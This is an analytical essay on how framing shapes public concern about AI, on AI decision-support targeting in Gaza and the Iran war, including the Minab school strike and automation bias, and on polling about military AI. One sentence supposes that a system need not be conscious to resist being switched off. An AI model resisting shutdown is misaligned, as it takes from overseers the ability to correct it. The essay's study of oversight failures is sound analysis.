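Some campaigners would be glad if talk of present harms crowded out talk of extinction. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) examines how to make Americans understand that AI can harm poor and minority communities. It identifies several habits of thought that stand in the way. People tend to see AI as an innovation that makes life easier, or as a luxury that some can't afford. They often assume the technology is objective and blame any harm on bad people who misuse it, so they see less need to regulate the industry.

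People also think of AI as something opposed to humanity, which might take their jobs or take over. The FrameWorks Institute argues that this idea can keep people from understanding how AI copies human prejudice, because they forget that humans choose the data, design the system and act on the results. This is a version of the distraction hypothesis, but it concerns how people understand AI rather than how many worries they can hold.

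The recommended remedy is to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then to add that it isn't aware or conscious the way humans are. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure some people who had said that AI might one day take over. When focus group participants had real-life examples to discuss, they also talked less about AI as an existential threat and more about preventing harm. One example was police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because past over-policing had led to more arrests there.

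This is the most direct evidence that talk of present harms can draw attention away from extinction, but it is weak. The focus groups had only 36 participants in total and no comparison group, according to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement. People who have just read about policing will talk about policing, whatever they still believe about a takeover. The reassurance also rests partly on the mistaken inference that AI isn't dangerous if it has no feelings. As García Martínez explains to legislators, a system does not need to be conscious to resist being switched off.

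FrameWorks also ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT came out. Participants read one short message or none. Explaining that people are involved at every stage of building AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by 4% in one version and 6% in another. Saying that AI "echoes" society's biases raised the belief that biased AI causes harm, but by less than 2%, which could be chance. A version that added unequal power to the metaphor raised it by 6.5%.

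These effects are modest, and some may not be real. FrameWorks tested 32 messages and generally counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. If it compared every message with the control group on five sets of questions, that would make 160 comparisons, of which about eight would pass by chance. The results it presents to support its recommendations all concern understanding. The surveys also asked about support for regulation and the importance of the issue, but none of the charts shows a change in either.

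The advice could still have a wide influence, because FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) turns it into a toolkit for campaigners on subjects from housing to education. If the approach does reduce fear of a takeover, each campaign could reduce it a little. A proper test would show randomly chosen people one of the policing or child welfare examples, without the line about consciousness, and then ask how likely they think humans are to lose control of AI.

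### Human-like language

Critics also say that AI warnings that describe a system as if it "thinks" or "decides" make people overestimate it and fear the wrong things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026.

Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbot technology or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Hou and colleagues prepared two versions of each set. Where one said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", the other had "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong.

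To judge the results, they used a measure called a Bayes factor:

$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{\text{probability of the results if there is an effect}}{\text{probability of the results if there is none}}$$

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of one tenth means they are ten times as probable if there is none. Unlike a p-value, it can therefore provide evidence that a text made no difference. When Hou and colleagues analysed the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included fear of losing control of AI and views of its overall impact on society.

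Hou and colleagues had a separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. They chose texts about risk because earlier work by Palm and colleagues (2025) suggested that such texts can shape how people see AI. People came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change.

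The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI, perhaps because the group was small and the questions asked before and after were not the same. Reading its grim account of catastrophe did not seem to change whether people expected AI to replace human workers, a familiar subject, much as Hoes and Gilardi would predict. The results were about seven times as probable if there was no change as if there was one. But the Doomsday group had no matching control group, and some people may have just repeated the message they had been paid to read.

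### Whether the effects last

All these researchers measured opinions within minutes of reading, and only Battiston and colleagues also went back to their participants later. Their participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI from a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and worse working conditions, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. It also at first raised the share of people who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points and mentions of job losses by 5.5 points.

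About two months later, 2,991 of the 11,418 participants answered a follow-up survey, and the differences between the groups were no longer detectable. The p-value for wanting intervention was 0.80, so chance alone would usually produce differences at least as large as those observed. Battiston and colleagues also found no lasting effect on support for any particular policy.

Some of the effect may have remained at the follow-up. If people from all the groups returned at the same rate, the follow-up included about 870 people from the control group and 690 who had read the pessimistic statement. With 64% wanting intervention, the margin of error for the difference between these groups would be about 5 points. The follow-up could therefore have detected the original effect of 6.7 points fairly reliably, but it could have missed one half that size. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of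 the German government also happened between the experiment and the follow-up, and may have made people forget a fictitious speech about AI.

Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that bringing a subject to mind has a briefer effect than giving people new information. If so, the effect of learning a striking fact about AI's electricity use, or of first encountering the argument for extinction risk, might last longer than the effect of a politician's speech. Nobody has checked this for the other texts described here.

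The initial effects were probably also larger than they would be in ordinary life. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and they could reread it. People scrolling past a headline don't pay that much attention. But they may see similar headlines every day for years, and Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up with repetition.

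### What framing changes

The table below compares the experiments. It includes only the main texts that warned about AI or explained it, and the test of human-like wording.

| Study | What people read | Main change | Other results | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi: 10,800 people, US and UK | Five headlines on existential risks | AI seemed more capable of causing them, by 0.25–0.28 points (scale 1–5) | No consistent change for immediate risks | None |
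| Brodeur and colleagues: 2,142 people, US | A paragraph on AI's electricity use | Expected effect on the environment fell by 29 points (scale −100 to 100) | Expected effect on humanity fell by 8–11 points | None |
| FrameWorks Institute: 7,867 people, US | A short explanation or metaphor | Understanding of bias and human involvement improved by up to about 7% | In separate focus groups, less talk of a takeover | None |
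| Hou and colleagues: 815 people, US | Articles with or without human-like wording | Little or none | A separate packet of warnings worsened views of AI's impact and of safety testing | None |
| Battiston and colleagues: 11,418 people, US, Germany and Italy | A politician's pessimistic statement | Mentions of job losses rose by 12.1 percentage points | Demand for intervention rose by 6.7 points | About two months later, no effect found |

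Strictly speaking, framing means changing the emphasis without changing the facts. Only the test of human-like wording comes close to testing that alone, and it showed almost no effect. The texts that changed people's minds contained different claims about AI. The messenger hardly mattered in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, although that might change with someone people already love or hate. A campaigner can probably spend less time choosing between "the system thinks" and "the system calculates" and more time choosing what to tell people.

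The texts also had less effect on answers to questions further from their subjects. Headlines about existential risks changed perceptions of AI's capability to cause immediate risks about half to two thirds as much as perceptions of its capability to cause existential ones, and the smaller change was not reliable. The electricity text changed views of AI's effect on humanity about a third as much as views of its effect on the environment. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement had about half as much effect on demand for intervention as on mentions of job losses, and no detectable effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs.

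That last result counts somewhat against the idea that people need a personal stake, because the statement was about the economy as a whole and people wanted politicians to act without feeling more threatened themselves. A more personal message might have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, by Anelli and colleagues, in which workers watched videos of AI doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for restrictive policies such as regulating AI or taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

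Changing what people say they want is easier than getting them to act on it. The pessimistic statement had no detectable effect on willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention, but 3.5 percentage points less likely to say they would sign any petition. Hearing both sides may have persuaded people that the subject mattered while leaving them unsure which petition to support.

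Campaigners against extinction and campaigners against present harms therefore have little reason to treat each other as rivals for individual readers' concern. Warnings of extinction don't noticeably reduce concern about present harms. There is only thin evidence on whether talk of present harms reduces concern about extinction, and it suggests such an effect only in focus groups where the researchers welcomed it. But neither side can expect much help from the other, since the spillover in these experiments was small and uncertain. One article also can't explain a lasting change in public opinion like the 2023 jump in Pew's polls. A more likely cause is years of news and daily experience of chatbots, which a half-hour experiment can't reproduce.

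## What AI targeting systems do, and what the Gaza and Iran cases show

In the framing experiments, the texts that changed people's minds made new claims about AI, so it matters whether such claims are true. Stories about air strikes planned with AI are especially hard to check because armies keep the details secret and the most revealing accounts come from anonymous sources. The software also works differently from what many readers would imagine.

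The systems in the news from Gaza and Iran are decision-support systems, military software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. An autonomous weapon, which can be as simple as a cheap drone that picks its own targets, needs no such approval. Even the most capable AI model is decision support if it only passes recommendations to an officer. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the long international debate about autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that might matter more.

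### From data to a strike

Procedures differ between armies, but the process usually runs roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and informants supply data, which the software combines, often on a single map.
2. The software looks for possible targets. It may match a location against a database of known military sites, or score how closely the data about a person or building resembles a pattern that it has learned.
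3. It lists the candidates and may rank them by military importance. Some systems also propose a weapon and a unit to fire it.
4. People review the list. Analysts check the evidence, lawyers check that the target is lawful, and a commander weighs the expected harm to civilians and decides.
5. Forces carry out the strike, and reports of the damage go back into the system for the next list.

Armies have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same figures. An officer can check that calculation by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. An officer can't check a score from one of these systems by hand, and it is often hard to tell how the system reached its result.

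Targeting software also passes on mistakes in its data. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, software that works as designed will still rank the building, match it with a missile and submit the strike for approval.

Scoring people creates a further problem when the group the army is looking for is small. Here is an invented example. Out of a million adults in a territory, 20,000 belong to an armed group. The software correctly marks 90% of the members and wrongly marks only 1% of everyone else. The share of marked people who are not members is

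$$\frac{0.01 \times 980{,}000}{0.01 \times 980{,}000 + 0.9 \times 20{,}000} = \frac{9{,}800}{27{,}800} \approx 0.35$$

More than a third of the names on the list are wrong, although the software wrongly flags only one non-member in a hundred. An army could truthfully report an error rate of either 1% or 35%, so an error rate means little without an explanation of what it measures.

### How human review can become a formality

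Even a person who approves every strike may miss such mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, names this bias as a main cause of the 1988 disaster in which an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian passenger plane and killed 290 civilians. The ship's combat system, which long predated modern AI, had labelled the plane with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew fired even though other data contradicted the label.

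Reviewers can also overlook a problem when the machine gives no warning, because they assume the software would have flagged anything wrong. This failure is harder to notice, since nobody has followed bad advice.

Both mistakes are more likely when time is short. Checking whether a building is still a barracks might mean comparing satellite pictures from several years or searching for the address online. An officer who has only a minute can do little more than confirm that the recommendation looks normal.

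There is some evidence against automation bias, though. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment that the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues, in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. More detailed information removed the difference. Psychologists call this reluctance to rely on machines algorithmic aversion, and Shereshevsky complains that much legal writing on military AI ignores it.

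Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Participants considering a hypothetical strike may also be more careful than officers who approve dozens a day and have seen the software be right most of the time. But the result is a good reason not to assume that people always defer to machines. Review can also become a formality without any psychological bias if commanders tell officers they don't need to check.

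### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said commanders did this in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. They described two systems: Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which deals with buildings and other physical objects, and Lavender, which deals with people. Nearly everything the public knows about how the army used them comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call, and from the Israeli military's replies.

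The first investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, came out in late 2023. It drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, who said that Gospel could generate targets almost automatically and much faster than people had before. This allowed the army to strike many homes where a single junior member of Hamas lived.

The second, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), appeared in April 2024 and drew on six intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to kill. They described how Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants (Fortune, 2024). The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army relied on it almost completely. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One said that he spent about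 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men so that the army could bomb them at home with their families.

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. At one hour per name, the same officer would need more than 4,600 working days. An army that wants to use a list that long within weeks therefore has to assign many reviewers or accept very short reviews.

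The 37,000 figure is the number of people the system marked for possible strikes, not the number the army attacked or killed. Abraham also reports that the army knew the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases. If that means 10% of the people it marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants or had only a loose connection to a militant group. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, also notes that this rate would mean thousands of misidentified civilians.

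The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) confirms that its intelligence analysts use both Gospel and Lavender. It has used Gospel since 2021 to suggest physical objects that analysts should examine for links to armed groups. It describes Lavender as a database that organizes existing intelligence about members of such groups. An analyst must independently examine every suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF denies that either tool selects targets on its own or can be the only basis for selecting them.

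In its 2024 reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" and not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. The reply contradicts the officers' description of a system that marked people as suspects.

On other points, the two sides contradict each other less than they seem. The IDF calls it "completely false" that its systems autonomously select targets, but Abraham reported that people did approve the targets, though far too quickly. The military mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they say people did. The rules could require a thorough examination even if some officers spent only 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, adds that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology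 to produce targets on a large scale.

Fortune could not verify what the unnamed officers said, and nobody outside the military can check whether analysts followed the rules. The officers' accounts are somewhat credible because six people described the same system and admitted taking part in something that reflected badly on them. But the same two publications ran both investigations, and the officers may have known only their own part of the war.

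Even if the officers are right about everything, AI's ability to supply more targets explains only some of the destruction, because people decided how many deaths to tolerate. According to +972 Magazine, the army's statements show that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. The magazine's sources said the army hit these mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. They also said that commanders knew roughly how many civilians each strike would kill and had sharply raised the number they would accept.

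### Maven and the language models in the Iran war

Maven, an American system, attracted similar attention. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Democracy Now! reports that Google, an early partner, pulled out after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and that the data company Palantir took over. Katrina Manson, who has written a book about the project, describes the result as "Google Earth for war", a map whose white dots show what is at each place and whether it is friendly.

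The current version, the Maven Smart System, covers most of the process from data to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained that it combines data from eight or nine systems that commanders used to consult separately, lets a commander pick out a target on the screen, and suggests which unit should attack it and with what weapon (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and by the White House's count it struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

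Maven also uses large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. From late 2024 it included Anthropic's model, Claude. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over the company's limits on such uses. Claude's role is less clear. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited task of scanning and summarizing relevant documents.

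These descriptions may not conflict. If someone asked a language model to list the missile batteries near the coast, it could look them up in records that analysts made years earlier. Someone could then say that the model suggested the targets, even though it discovered none of them. Albergotti's sources say that the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases come from a list that the United States has built up over decades. No public evidence shows how many of the 13,000 targets were identified by AI and how many came from that list.

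### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

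The reported death toll varies by source and date. In mid-March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put it at 165 or more and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at 175 or more. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) counted 168 students and 14 teachers, a total of 182. ARY News may have counted the teachers twice, because Iranian state media had given 168 as the total for everyone killed.

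Later counts are lower and more reliable. In April the local prosecutor reduced the official death toll from 168 to 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and an unborn child. By October, Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

Some people doubted the early counts because they came from the Iranian government. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the journalist Banafsheh Zand asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The school had both boys and girls. Airwars cites an Iranian news agency's description of a two-storey building with boys on the ground floor and girls above, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead students. Most early coverage and some later articles called it a girls'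 school.

### How the explanation changed

In the first days, people argued mainly about which country had hit the school. Some social media accounts blamed a failed Iranian rocket and shared a photograph as proof. New Lines Magazine reports that the photograph showed a place about 800 miles away, with snow-capped mountains that are not visible from Minab. PolitiFact also corrected a false claim that Iranian officials had confessed.

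People then asked whether AI, and Claude in particular, had chosen the school. This seemed plausible because news outlets had reported that the military was using Claude to select targets in Iran, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was only days old. When Futurism asked whether AI had played a role in the bombing, the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny it. US Central Command, which ran the war, declined to answer The Philadelphia Inquirer because the investigation was still open. These responses sustained the suspicion, but they weren't evidence either way, since a military under investigation might say the same about any possible cause.

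*AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026), a Philadelphia Inquirer column published on March 8, argued that the debate about AI was hiding the responsibility of the people who had waged the war. This early objection did not depend on the facts about Claude.

On March 11, the *New York Times* reported the preliminary findings of the military's own inquiry. Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the school as a military target. The school had been walled off from the base, with its own entrance, since about 2016. According to Gizmodo, officials told the *Times* that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable.

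A week later, Albergotti's article blamed only people. He wrote that human analysts had missed the changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He thought AI was unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can, and even an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of an AI system asked to look for such information, but it doesn't show that the AI in use was doing so, or that it played no part in what happened.

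The fullest account so far, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), suggests both early versions were too simple. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described a series of smaller failures. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The old record went into Maven along with other possible targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The government had demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalize the targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing the target lists from hours to minutes.

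The officials said some Central Command staff had also relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. This looks like the less noticeable kind of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

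The investigation also found failures that had little to do with software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school site. Such a review was not mandatory and might not have caught the mistake, but it had become routine in recent years.

The evidence therefore points to an old error in a human-made database, which people passed through fast software and a weakened review. It does not support the claim that Claude chose the school. The database explanation still depends on unnamed officials, who may have their own reasons for blaming the software or the staff cuts. Nobody has shown that going without AI would have prevented the strike. Crootof cites two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed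 at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. In both, people took ambiguous information as proof of a legitimate target, which Crootof blames on confirmation bias.

An official explanation may take longer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. No release had made the news by early December. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The finding is not binding, and it concerns whether American forces did enough to verify the target, which they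 had to do whether or not they used AI.

### What the cases show about AI safety

AI safety includes harm from error and misuse, so these cases belong to it even if nobody ever loses control of an AI system. They are most useful as examples of weak oversight. In both wars, a person had to approve each strike, which is the safeguard governments usually mention when people worry about military AI. If the accounts from Gaza and Minab are even roughly right, that safeguard is inadequate unless the person has time, access to the evidence and permission to say no.

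Targeting software can increase harm by finding more targets, even when it makes no mistakes. Shereshevsky and a colleague, Yuval Shany, point out that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. In the past, armies left many lawful targets alone, partly because finding them took so much work. In their example, a traditional process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army could then cause far more destruction without breaking any law. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical and that a determined army might cause as much destruction without such software.

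Scale also complicates the claim that AI will make war more precise. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place, but an army carries out three times as many strikes, the number of wrongly hit places rises by half. Researchers would need error rates for strikes with and without AI to tell whether something like this happened in Iran, and no public source gives them.

Responsibility is also a problem, though the cases show confusion in practice more than a gap in the rules. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. Armies hold commanders responsible for the strikes they approve. But if an analyst expects the software to catch old data, its maker expects the military to keep the data current, and a commander assumes both have done their jobs, nobody checks the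 data. Crootof adds that the law offers victims little after an accident, because war crimes require a wilful act and compensation is not guaranteed. She proposes new ways to compensate victims, which would also give armies a reason to learn from their mistakes.

None of these cases shows an AI system pursuing goals of its own. Nobody has reported that Lavender, Gospel or Maven deceived its operators, resisted correction or did anything except process the data it received. Anyone who concluded from Minab that "the AI decided to bomb a school" would be wrong. The cases are relevant to loss of control because people can't supervise a machine that produces results faster than they can examine them. Someone who learned this from Minab could apply it to much more advanced AI too.

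A vivid case can therefore make people both more concerned about AI and less accurate about it. The first version of a story arrives when the pictures are new and the audience is largest, and corrections follow over months. People who stopped following the news from Minab in the first two weeks may still think Claude picked the target. Those who stopped after Albergotti's article may think AI had nothing to do with it, but the reported findings of the Pentagon's investigation fit neither belief.

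The most vivid part of a story is also rarely the most important cause of what happened. Most people have used a chatbot, and they can picture one sending missiles to a school more easily than they can picture an unlinked database or a team cut from ten people to one, although the database and the staff cuts may explain more. Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability would suggest that a single memorable strike can also make such mistakes seem more common than they are. Albergotti compares this with self-driving cars. He thinks they have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but says that a single accident ended Uber's programme.

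Campaigners also take a risk if they make the inaccurate claim that Claude bombed a school, because people who later hear it corrected will have a reason to distrust warnings about AI, including sound ones. Campaigners could say instead that American forces hit a school because of an outdated record, after some staff had trusted AI software to catch such mistakes. That is consistent with what investigators have reportedly found, though the full report could still change that account.

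## Whether learning about military AI raises concern about AI

Few Americans have heard much about the use of AI in the Iran war. In a September 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs, a foreign policy research organization, and the polling company YouGov, only 8% had heard "a lot" about it, according to Mother Jones. In February, 48% of American adults had told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI in general. Mother Jones also reports that almost two thirds had heard "only a little" about AI in the war and four in ten "nothing at all", but with the 8% these figures add up to well over 100%. They would make sense if the two thirds included the four in ten and the remaining respondents chose a middle answer.

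Jonathan Guyer, a co-author of the survey, thinks people would be "pretty shocked" to learn that the software they use for homework is also used by intelligence officers. Slingshot's poll gives some reason to doubt this, since a plurality supported using AI to find targets in Iran. However, the question did not mention the school in Minab.

Someone who learns about Minab might turn against the use of AI to find targets, change their mind about who deserves the blame when a strike goes wrong, or become more worried about AI in general, including systems unrelated to war. A person could easily show one of these effects without the others. Campaigners who hope that military cases will make people care about AI safety need those cases to raise concern about AI in general, but most of the research measures support for AI weapons.

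Fear of AI doesn't depend on knowing about its use in war. Mother Jones also cites a Politico survey in which more than 60% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI will kill everyone. So few people had closely followed the use of AI in the Iran war that most of these respondents can't have got the idea that way.

### Reactions to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Many Americans who heard anything about military AI in early 2026 may have heard about the limits Anthropic set on military use of its model. Three polls conducted within two weeks of each other covered issues in the dispute over those limits.

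The polling company Morning Consult questioned 1,976 American adults for ITIF on February 25, three days before the war with Iran began and while the Pentagon was still threatening Anthropic. ITIF (2026) reports that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision to use lethal force, and that 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to the memo's heading, the public "demands" human control of AI, but according to a later passage, the public is still forming its views. Both may be true, because people can be sure that a human should decide whom to kill without having heard of Anthropic's contract. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing with this principle, and support might well have been lower if the question had set human control against speed or the lives of American soldiers.

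Between March 6 and 8, after the war had started, Morning Consult polled another 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. About three quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons (ARI, 2026). The group had an obvious interest in this result, since one of its vice presidents had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic. But the result of ITIF's poll was in the same direction, and ITIF usually opposes restrictions on AI.

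People were less united on whether companies should set the limits. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a majority in its title. In a March 6 to 9 poll, YouGov (2026) found only a plurality, with 44% in favor of letting AI companies limit how the military uses their tools and 25% against. The other 31% took neither side, which is plausible for a dispute that many people had barely heard of.

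These answers don't measure concern about AI very well. Someone might side with Anthropic because they dislike President Trump, object to the government spying on Americans, or think any business should be free to choose its customers. Someone else might be very worried about AI and still think that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight.

The dispute is also an early test of whether people adopt party leaders' views on AI. A Republican administration had taken a clear side, so Zaller's model predicts that Republicans who follow politics would move towards its position. Among Republicans who knew about the dispute, ITIF found that 44% thought the Pentagon's position was necessary for national security, 39% called it overreach and 16% were unsure. If the sample included about 300 of these Republicans, the margin of error for the gap between 44% and 39% would be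 about 10 points, so either side could have been ahead. These Republicans had clearly not united behind the administration, although the poll was taken very early in the dispute.

### Which military uses people accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives a much more detailed picture of public opinion on military AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey finished before the Iran war began, so it shows what people thought before the strikes made news.

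Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses of AI, on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine:

| Role of the AI | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses information in advance | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
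| Makes suggestions that people can accept or reject | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Ratings of the lethal uses fell as the AI did more, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself got the lowest average rating everywhere. But that average was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The question described this weapon as a defence system. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people with moral objections to autonomous weapons would oppose an attacking one more strongly.

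Identifying targets for air strikes is closest to what armies reportedly did with AI in Gaza and Iran, and its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in all nine countries. Respondents were not told that the list of targets might contain mistakes or how long anyone would spend checking it.

This suggests another explanation for why Slingshot's respondents leaned against AI in war but supported its use in Iran. The story about Anthropic in the general question may have made them think of fully autonomous weapons, the use people like least, while the question about Iran described decision support, which people tend to accept.

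It also means that officials can meet the public's main objection without making anyone safer. Mother Jones quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators in May that "AI is not making lethal decisions." That statement would satisfy the 79% who want a human to decide, but it would still be true if an officer had spent only 20 seconds on the decision. News about Minab could change the minds of people who already accept target lists only if they learned that human review can fail, which is harder to explain than the danger of a killer robot.

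### What goes with support for military AI

Jungherr and colleagues then examined which attitudes go with support for the six uses taken together. Leaving out age, education and gender, their model is roughly

$$\text{support} = \text{country average} + 0.45B + 0.17H + 0.10R + 0.10C - 0.02T - 0.01P$$

$B$ is how beneficial a person thinks AI is for society, and $R$ is how risky they think it is. $H$ is how willing they are to see their country use military force, $C$ is their confidence in international rules and institutions, and $T$ is their trust in China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. $P$ is principled opposition to lethal autonomy, the belief that it is always wrong to let machines make life-and-death decisions. All six use seven-point scales.

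If two people in the same country agree on everything except AI's benefits, which one scores at 3 and the other at 5, the model predicts that the second will rate military AI 0.9 points higher. If they instead differ only on principled opposition, also by two points, the predicted difference is 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Moral objections do matter for the weapon they are about. The table below puts the attitudes on an equal footing by measuring each one in units of its own typical spread:

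| Attitude | Effect on support for all six uses | Effect on support for the fully autonomous lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Machines should never make life-and-death decisions | −0.02 | −0.17 |

("Effect" here means only that the two go together.)

Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people treat military AI largely as an extension of AI in general, and that experience with "smart toasters" might matter more than fear of killer robots. The remark about toasters goes beyond their evidence, because none of their questions about benefits measured everyday experience with AI. They asked whether AI will help the economy grow, help governments plan and manage crises, help parties reach voters and help humanity deal with existential threats. The question about governments and crises also resembles some of the military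 uses, which may explain part of the strong connection.

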